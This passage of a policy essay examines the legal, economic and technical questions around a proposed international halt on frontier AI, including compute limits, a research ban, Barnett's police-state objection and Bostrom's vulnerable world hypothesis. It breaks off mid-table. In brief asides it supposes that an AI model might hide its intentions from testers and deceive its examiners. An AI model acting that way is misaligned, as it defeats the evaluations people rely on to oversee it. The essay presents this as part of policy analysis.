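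The closest American precedent for foreign inspectors on private premises is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows routine visits to declared chemical plants and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The 1998 law that put the convention into effect requires officials to ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, for any reason, the government must get a warrant from a judge. A routine visit needs only an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to suspect a violation. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, and the president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security.

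A similar law could protect the owners of data centres, but it would make the halt somewhat harder to enforce. The MIRI agreement gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. A judge can act that quickly, but might not find probable cause if the evidence came from a Chinese intelligence agency that refused to reveal its source. The United States would then have to break either the agreement or its own law. No country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years, so American courts did not have to settle such a conflict.

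### Inquiry and speech

The research ban restricts speech most directly, because it covers publishing and teaching as well as experiments. Its main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act's rule on nuclear weapons information, known as "born secret".

In 1979 the government used this rule to ask a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews, and the magazine planned to publish his article as a criticism of nuclear secrecy. Such an order is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts almost never allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

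In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren still granted the order blocking publication. He accepted that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press. But he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish worthless. Advocates of a halt make much the same argument about superintelligence.

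The order lasted about six months. Other people had worked out similar information, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing it, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The magazine published the article that November. Supporters of a research ban can therefore cite one judge's reasoning but no binding decision. They would also have a harder case to make, because the government could tell Judge Warren that hydrogen bombs existed and worked, whereas a court asked to suppress a paper on cheaper training would have to rely on forecasts. And thousands of AI researchers already have the knowledge needed to develop the next method, so several might find it independently, as happened with the bomb.

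A dispute over encryption raised the question of whether computer code counts as speech. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon, so anyone who wanted to publish it where foreigners could read it needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and sued because he wanted to discuss its code openly with other scientists. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. They found the licensing system unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court never issued a new decision.

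Other appeals courts have treated code as speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, the court allowed restrictions aimed at what code does rather than what it expresses. By that reasoning, a limit on the size of training runs would probably be upheld, because it applies to operating a machine, whatever its owner wants to say. But a ban on publishing or teaching a better training method restricts the ideas themselves. The technical body's power to redraw the list of banned topics also resembles the discretion the judges in *Bernstein* objected to.

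The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. But that law covered only help given in coordination with the groups, while the research ban would also cover independent speech.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as unavoidable. They suggest governments could start with restrictions on publication and funding. Cutting funding is legally safe, since nobody has a right to a research grant, but it would barely affect private companies, which do much of the most advanced work. Restricting publication would affect them, but it is the measure most likely to fail in court.

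### Property and the use of computers

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but it rarely prevents the government from acting. Owners would normally keep their chips under the MIRI agreement, so courts would have to decide when a restriction amounts to a taking.

A government that bans one harmful use of property seldom has to compensate the owner. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when Kansas outlawed alcohol. A company that built a data centre to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP would be in a similar position, though it could still use the chips for permitted work. An owner would have a stronger claim if the technical body ordered it to switch everything off because inspectors could not verify the hardware. A government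 that seized chips would almost certainly have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required compensation when the government made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop.

A developer's trade secrets could be worth more than its hardware. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government can be found to have taken them if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential. Inspectors from a country with competing companies would see a developer's code, which could lose its commercial value even if no files were removed. Congress addressed this problem for chemical firms in a 1998 law that lets them sue the United States if international inspectors take their property. A similar rule for AI would shift some of the cost from a few companies to taxpayers, though a payment would not restore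 a lost lead over competitors.

The controls would also affect university researchers. MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s, so laboratories with slightly larger clusters would normally have to send their machines to a shared facility.

The controls would affect the wider public mainly by limiting the supply of chips. People could keep using existing AI services, but the council could cap annual chip production at a level that allows for replacement and what Scher and colleagues call "modest expansion". If demand grew faster, prices would rise for everyone. Countries outside the agreement could lose more, because the coalition might also bar them from renting its chips or using its AI models over the internet.

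### The right to compute

Some American states have instead moved towards a legal right to own and use computers. Pluribus News' *Right to Compute Bills Push Back on AI Regulation* traces the movement to earlier campaigns over access to cryptography and, more recently, cryptocurrency. Montana's governor signed the first such law on 16 April 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). The think tank compares the new laws to protections for free speech and a free press.

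The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to compute from the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. It requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few such laws survive it. The act counts algorithms and software as computational resources, so it protects training methods as well as chips.

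The act would still not prevent a halt, because it binds only state and local government and leaves federal law in force. A training run that Congress had outlawed would also no longer have a lawful purpose. A state trying to impose similar limits could easily argue that preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, but it would also have to show that the limits were necessary, and experts disagree about that.

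So far Montana's Right to Compute Act has mostly affected local planning. A company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of county voters for any such project. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, reports that the county's commissioners did not know whether they could legally regulate it, even though the act lists preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest. On 4 November 2026 CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula under the act over a zoning change that stopped the company from expanding. The company argues that a blanket ban is not narrowly tailored, according to Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*. In both disputes, a stronger right for owners leaves residents with less control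 over local laws.

More states have considered right-to-compute bills than have passed them. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators and whose *Right to Compute Act* shares much of its wording with Montana's. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* adds South Dakota to the list and reports that a similar measure failed in Idaho. One New Hampshire bill passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). An Ohio committee approved an amended bill on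 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

### Choice of work

A halt would end some careers. The main loss would fall on the 5,000 or so people at leading companies, most of whom could find other well-paid work in computing. American courts give little protection, since they generally let governments regulate or close an occupation if there is a reasonable basis for doing so. Officials could also monitor the employment of anyone who had previously worked on a restricted topic, so a person whose research was legal in 2025 could remain under observation for decades.

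The draft does not say whether a researcher may refuse an interview with American or Chinese officials. If Congress made the interviews compulsory, an American could still refuse to answer questions that might lead to prosecution in the United States. Fear of prosecution in China would not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that the right to silence does not cover foreign prosecutions. The Chinese government could supervise interviews with Chinese researchers, and few people would report a secret state project in front of the state's officials.

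Scher and colleagues think monitoring chip companies would be cheaper than monitoring their individual workers, since no small group could build an advanced chip factory alone. Most of the million workers would keep their jobs, with more inspectors on site, but the engineers who design faster AI chips would have to stop that work.

### A people's control over its own laws

Voters everywhere, including in the United States, would lose some control over technology policy. An American majority that wanted to resume AI development could not loosen the rules without China's consent, and could leave the agreement only by first giving up the country's large computing clusters.

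The technical body's power to redefine banned research also raises a constitutional problem. A federal appeals court considered a milder case in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). After ratifying the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the member countries had agreed on how much of a pesticide the United States could produce. The judges held that American courts could not enforce such later decisions as law, partly because letting an international body make American law would be constitutionally doubtful. Congress could approve each change to the AI rules, but it would be too slow for the director's emergency limits, which last only 30 days.

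Countries without a council seat would have even less protection. MIRI describes the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, and about 6.5 billion people live outside those two countries. Each member country would have a representative in the division that classifies research, so it could argue about which topics are banned. But it could not block a decision, and its parliament would have to punish citizens for breaking rules that the United States and China could approve over its objections. A country could avoid that duty by not joining, but it would lose access to chips.

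### The objection from rights

Libertarians hold that people have rights to their labour and property that a government may not override for the general good. In their view, someone who buys chips and runs calculations on them, or who publishes an algorithm, has wronged nobody. They think the state may punish a person who uses AI to steal or kill, but may not forbid everyone a tool because somebody might misuse it. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* similarly argues that the law should focus on "bad conduct, not tools", and that state laws already prohibit almost all harmful uses of AI. It also criticises as arbitrary the compute thresholds in President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded.

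The MIRI thresholds are open to the same criticism, since they were deliberately set with a wide margin and would forbid many harmless training runs. But punishing misconduct afterwards is no use against the disaster that advocates of a halt fear, in which a developer who meant no harm loses control of a system and no court survives to hear the case.

Supporters of a halt reply that property rights have never included a right to expose other people to grave danger without their consent. For example, nobody may enrich uranium in a garage, however carefully they do it. Robert Nozick, probably the best-known libertarian philosopher, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may forbid an activity that is too risky to others before it has harmed anyone. He said they must compensate those the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is not allowed to drive.

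The reply is most convincing against a company that wants to train a system far beyond today's, if the risk is anywhere near the 10 per cent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts. It is weaker against a professor who teaches a more efficient training method, because she endangers others only through what someone else might later do with the idea. A government could use the same argument to ban much of chemistry and biology. Advocates would restrict her anyway, because the limits on companies would fail if such methods spread. They would be appealing to necessity, without claiming that she violates anyone's rights, so by Nozick's standard she has a good claim to compensation.

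Whether the controls violate rights also depends on the size of the risk. Driving endangers other people, but few libertarians would ban it. Someone who thinks a large training run is about as dangerous as a car journey will see the whole agreement as violating rights, even with compensation. The principle that people shouldn't be put at risk without their consent also limits the enforcers, since bombing a data centre would endanger its neighbours.

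## Would the controls have to tighten the longer a halt lasted?

The MIRI agreement would ban research like the professor's because the agreement's limits on chips and training are fixed, while the compute needed to build a model of a given ability keeps falling. If methods kept improving, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and within a few years they might be looking for computers that ordinary people own. The ban is meant to prevent this. How intrusive a long halt became would therefore depend mostly on how fast methods improved and how well the ban worked.

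### How fast the chip limit would shrink

Scher and colleagues assume, from historical trends, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same level of assurance, governments would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster by the same factor. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, the limit after *t* years would be:

16 ÷ 3ᵗ

If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 H100 chips to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two. After 3.5 to 4.6 years, it would reach the level of most consumer hardware, which is a third to a tenth of an H100. At 2025 prices, a cluster at the limit would cost about $500,000 at first, $170,000 after a year and $55,000 after two. The rule would affect university laboratories first, then small firms, then people with expensive workstations, and finally gamers.

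These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict when a halt would fail. They assume that governments want to keep exactly the margin of safety they started with, and nobody knows how large that margin is. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, 10,000 times the legal ceiling of 10²⁴. If the compute required fell threefold each year, the model would fit under the ceiling after 8.4 years, and the owner of 16 hidden chips would then need two more years to train it. If a dangerous model would take only 10²⁶ FLOP today, it would fit under the ceiling after 4.2 years. A government that knew the true figure could leave the chip limit alone for a while, but one that did not would have to tighten the limit early or risk tightening it too late.

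Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt would let two chips do the work of 16, and inspectors might not learn of it if the inventor kept it secret.

Hardware is also improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to monitor chips, puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the price of a given capability almost fourfold each year, so that what cost $500,000 at the start would cost about $8,000 after three years. The agreement's ban on designing better AI chips is meant to stop the hardware gains.

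### Is threefold the right rate?

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the figure's 95 per cent range as a wide 1.5 to 64 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives about threefold, based on how fast the price of running open models fell after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times.

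Other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, though it describes this method as quite unreliable. About a month after the agreement came out, Scher did his own analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and measured how steeply the line fell. The median was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60. Taking other studies into account, he expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

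The table applies the same sum to these rates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chip limit after one year | Limit reaches consumer computers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 8 to 2.7 | 2.2 to 7.3 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 5.3 | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1.6 | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| MIRI, forecast | 20 times | 0.8 | 1.3 to 1.7 years |
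| MIRI, highest estimate | 60 times | 0.3 | 11 to 15 months |

Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. The higher figures describe catch-up progress, which is how little compute a follower needs to match what somebody else has already built. Followers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. In an early example, researchers kept 97 per cent of a language model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation can't take a follower past the best existing model.

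If a halt began before anyone had built a dangerous model, the slower rate at which developers reach new abilities would therefore matter most. If a dangerous model already existed, the faster rate would apply, and a limit of 16 chips might be out of date within a year.

### Banning research or watching private computers

Governments would have some options before they had to inspect homes. *The Closing Window* suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the chip limit, or asking internet providers to look for traffic between machines training a model together. That search would mean examining the connections of people who have nothing to do with AI. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controls on compute would probably become infeasible.

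Scher and colleagues propose banning the research instead. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable even if they could. The choice is between heavy restrictions on perhaps tens of thousands of specialists and lighter surveillance of billions of people. Anyone who values privacy has reason to prefer the restrictions, although the specialists would bear a burden that everyone else escaped.

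The research ban would have to be nearly complete, though. If leaks and secret work still cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 each year, the chip limit would reach consumer computers after 9.5 to 12.5 years. At a factor of 1.2, it would take 21 to 28 years. The drafters want a halt that could last decades, so a ban that only slowed research would delay the surveillance of private computers without ruling it out.

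### Barnett's argument that a long halt needs a police state

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that this problem makes an indefinite pause a bad goal. He later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. His argument begins with a comparison to tax havens, which survive because each one gains by undercutting the rest, even though most governments would like to stop companies from moving profits there. A country that built advanced AI while others held back might gain far more, he argued, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.

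Breaking the halt would also become cheaper over time. Using one estimate of the human brain's computing power, Barnett reasoned that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the MIRI agreement's ceiling and cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has roughly halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban on hardware made computing 11 times as expensive, the effect would wear off in about a decade. Better methods often come from small experiments and published papers, so stopping them would require worldwide monitoring and police who suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

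He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, and might need wars against countries that refused to join. He feared that the effects of such a state would outlast it, as East Germans' political attitudes still differ from West Germans' decades after reunification. There is also a danger that nobody could remove the police state, which would make the tyranny permanent.

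Barnett also thought that a pause meant to be short could easily become long. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors, supposedly for three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactor in 2023. With AI, governments might demand proof of safety before lifting a pause, but a model might hide its intentions from testers, and no known method can prove that it isn't. Unused chips and untried ideas would accumulate during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability. Officials who foresaw the jump would have another reason to extend the pause.

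He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the evidence fell well short of showing that one was imminent. He and MIRI thus disagree largely about the size of the danger, since both expect that uncontrolled progress would eventually force governments to monitor ordinary computers.

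### Could a halt avoid that?

Advocates reply first that a halt need not last long enough to reach that point. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting only for several years of success in making AI pursue intended aims, expert agreement on methods for superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that would proceed carefully. An earlier scientific moratorium did end. In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules. But they could contain a microbe in a laboratory and test whether it survived outside, and no equivalent test exists for a model that might be deceiving its examiners. Several years is also about how long the chip limit would take to reach home computers at a threefold rate, so the research ban would still have to work in the meantime.

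A more technical reply is that a ceiling on training would itself slow the improvement of methods, because developers could not train larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. Most of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2023 may therefore have come from using more compute with two inventions that work best at large scale. If so, people with small hidden clusters would gain least from ideas that only help in large runs.

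But the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments left out some important sources of improvement. Epoch AI notes that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, probably because companies had better training data. Preparing data needs less compute than a large training run, so a compute ceiling would probably slow research without stopping it. Investors and engineers might also leave the field if companies could no longer sell better models, which would slow research further.

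Governments could also limit the supply of chips. The council could cap production to keep the stock from growing too large for inspectors to track. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this for their main plan because people would lose current AI services. Either measure would make large secret projects harder, but neither would remove the gaming computers people already own.

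Opponents of Barnett's conclusion also point out that societies have suppressed technologies with ordinary regulation. American nuclear power capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements, which did not require a police state. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. These cases weaken his claim that strong incentives always defeat a ban. But reactors and enrichment plants are large and hard to hide, while a better training method is a few pages of text. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme at sites much smaller than a power station.

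### When AI can do the research

All these replies assume that people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, interviews with scientists and limits on their publications become much less useful, and governments would have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones.

The change may be close. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*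 (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the chip limit would reach consumer computers in 1.8 to 2.3 years instead of 3.5 to 4.6. This is only an illustration, because METR measured progress in models' abilities, and better methods are one of several causes of that progress.

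Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They moved their forecast earlier mainly because of METR's assessment, and they now call for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown.

Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave a more mixed picture in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR measures a task's length by the time people take to do it, and had earlier found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. After METR added much longer tasks, it found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability,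 its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared projections based on METR's benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected length was 33 times the length OpenAI had measured and 41 times the length Google had measured.

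These results are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory alone, but they are less reassuring about the chip limit. Choosing a research direction takes judgement, whereas AI does best at work that is easy to check, such as finding training methods that need less compute. Anyone can test such a method by measuring the compute used and the score of the finished model.

A halt that allowed such a system to exist would need different controls. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on a few chips, below the 16-chip limit. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors would therefore have to extend their checks on AI use to small clusters, and would be observing ordinary users as well as developers.

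Ordering a company to delete a dangerous model would not solve the problem. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and engineers save many versions along the way. Even if the company were sure it had deleted every copy, a rival government could not confirm it. While the weights remain inside a company, inspectors can concentrate on that company. Once somebody publishes or steals them, there may be thousands of owners to find.

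### The cost of starting late

Governments that might ever want a halt have a reason to prepare early, because some of the developments that would make one harder are difficult to undo. *The Closing Window* sorts these developments by how reversible they are. Continued algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. The scattering of chips and society's dependence on AI are difficult to reverse, while companies' political influence and states' refusal to admit inspectors are reversible. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips in secret before it began.

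Nobody can know when it would be too late, because developers cannot measure in advance what a model will be able to do. The recommended preparations are fairly mild. Governments could encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, require new chips to report their location, make companies report dangerous abilities, and keep chip-making machines out of countries unlikely to cooperate with inspectors.

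People who fear the enforcer may object even to these steps, since much of the equipment for slowing AI could also be used to halt it. Their objection is strongest if a halt will never be necessary, because the public would then have accepted tracking for nothing. But if a frightening model would eventually lead governments to impose a halt, delaying it could leave people with less freedom. A late halt might have to restrict everyone who owned a capable computer, while an early one would mainly restrict a few companies and specialists, though it would also forbid many models that would have done no harm.

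## Does the danger justify stronger policing and global governance?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for accepting such restrictions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which covers dangerous technologies in general. He argued that if science eventually produced something that civilisation could not survive under its present institutions, governments might need far stronger policing and global governance, though he did not say that they should build either now. He also distinguished dangers that require watching individuals from dangers that require agreements between states. Superintelligence currently belongs mostly to the second group, but that may change.

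### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black one would, by default, destroy the civilisation that drew it. People have drawn many balls and none has been black, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's world, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed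 every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly.

In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after nuclear explosions destroyed the first few cities, governments would confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order would collapse and factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build them any more.

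The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States have limited powers of preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose it.
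- The world has limited global governance. No mechanism reliably solves problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their national security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such a death toll would be more than twice that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of the population. He set the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who deeply distrust governments would accept much more surveillance if it were truly necessary to prevent destruction on this scale.

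Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and did not try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Different dangers, different remedies

In the easy nuclear weapons case, the danger comes from individuals and depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could spend that year making a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The threat of prison would not deter everyone, so the police would have to stop attackers before they acted. One country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others, so global governance might also be necessary.

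A second kind of danger comes from powerful states with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, a scenario he calls "safe first strike". Whichever side struck first would have survived relatively unharmed, and fear of being attacked could have been enough to start a war. Watching private citizens would not prevent such a war, but a global authority could order states to dismantle their weapons and inspect them for compliance. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might even make war more likely in this scenario, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

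In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20°C. Nobody could cause this disaster alone, but each person contributes a tiny amount and has a small reason to continue. He guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population into an action that would ruin everyone if that many people took it. Governments could punish polluters afterwards, so they would not have to watch everybody, but they would need a way to stop countries from leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others.

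The last kind is an accident that responsible people fail to foresee. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In 1942 physicists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation was correct. Bostrom's purest example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

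Bostrom distinguishes an accident from a race by asking whether the people in charge would still go ahead if they could coordinate with everyone else. Suppose the Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They might still have tested the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom classes that as a race, even though nobody would have intended the disaster. In a pure accident, the authorities would approve the experiment, so giving them more power would not help unless they also assessed risks better.

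### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station watches the recording. The officer can question the wearer through the device or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

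People may take off the tag only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both people and AI check the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of everything such a system could be used for.

Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of GDP after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries and slightly over without that adjustment. The $140 is the price at which the system would become affordable, and he does not say that anyone could provide it for that today. He adds that it might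 pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes. The calculation leaves out the burden on the people wearing the tags, though he acknowledges elsewhere that they might become more guarded and conventional if they believed that everything they did was recorded.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom argues that a civilisation that wanted a general ability to survive black balls would need both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. This gives people a reason to support both, and the reason is stronger the more likely his hypothesis is to be true. But he does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them, and he does not recommend that governments introduce freedom tags. He acknowledges saying "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, because he considers them well known.

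The powers he has in mind are also narrower than the label suggests. The police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and the global institutions would need to solve only problems that could devastate civilisation. But he does not insist that these institutions be democratic or even multilateral. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower could fill the role if it became dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. Many people who would accept treaty inspections would reject that arrangement.

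He also considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might allow only days or hours to respond. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it. As practical first steps, he suggests much milder measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and protection for whistleblowers.

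Critics and journalists have often missed these qualifications. In a 2022 talk, the investor Peter Thiel read out Bostrom's four theoretically possible responses (restricting technology, making human motives less diverse, preventive policing and global governance) as a programme for the world. But Bostrom had rejected the first two as general solutions, and argued that ending invention everywhere would itself be an existential catastrophe. Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had suggested implementing the tags, though he told the paper in the same article that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

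The misreading is partly his own fault. He published in a policy journal, and in a box of policy implications on the first page he writes that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to cope with some inventions in synthetic biology. He ends by telling readers with influence over policing and global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection. A reader could easily take this for a recommendation, especially since he writes so little about how such powers might go wrong.

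### Where superintelligence fits

Bostrom puts the race to build superintelligence in the same category as a safe first strike. In a note, he describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The developer gains from launching early, while the whole world shares the danger. Each of his other categories also describes a way AI could go wrong, though he does not make these comparisons himself.

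| Bostrom's category | Example | Main remedy | A similar danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | easy nuclear weapons | preventive policing | superintelligence becomes cheap enough for individuals to build |
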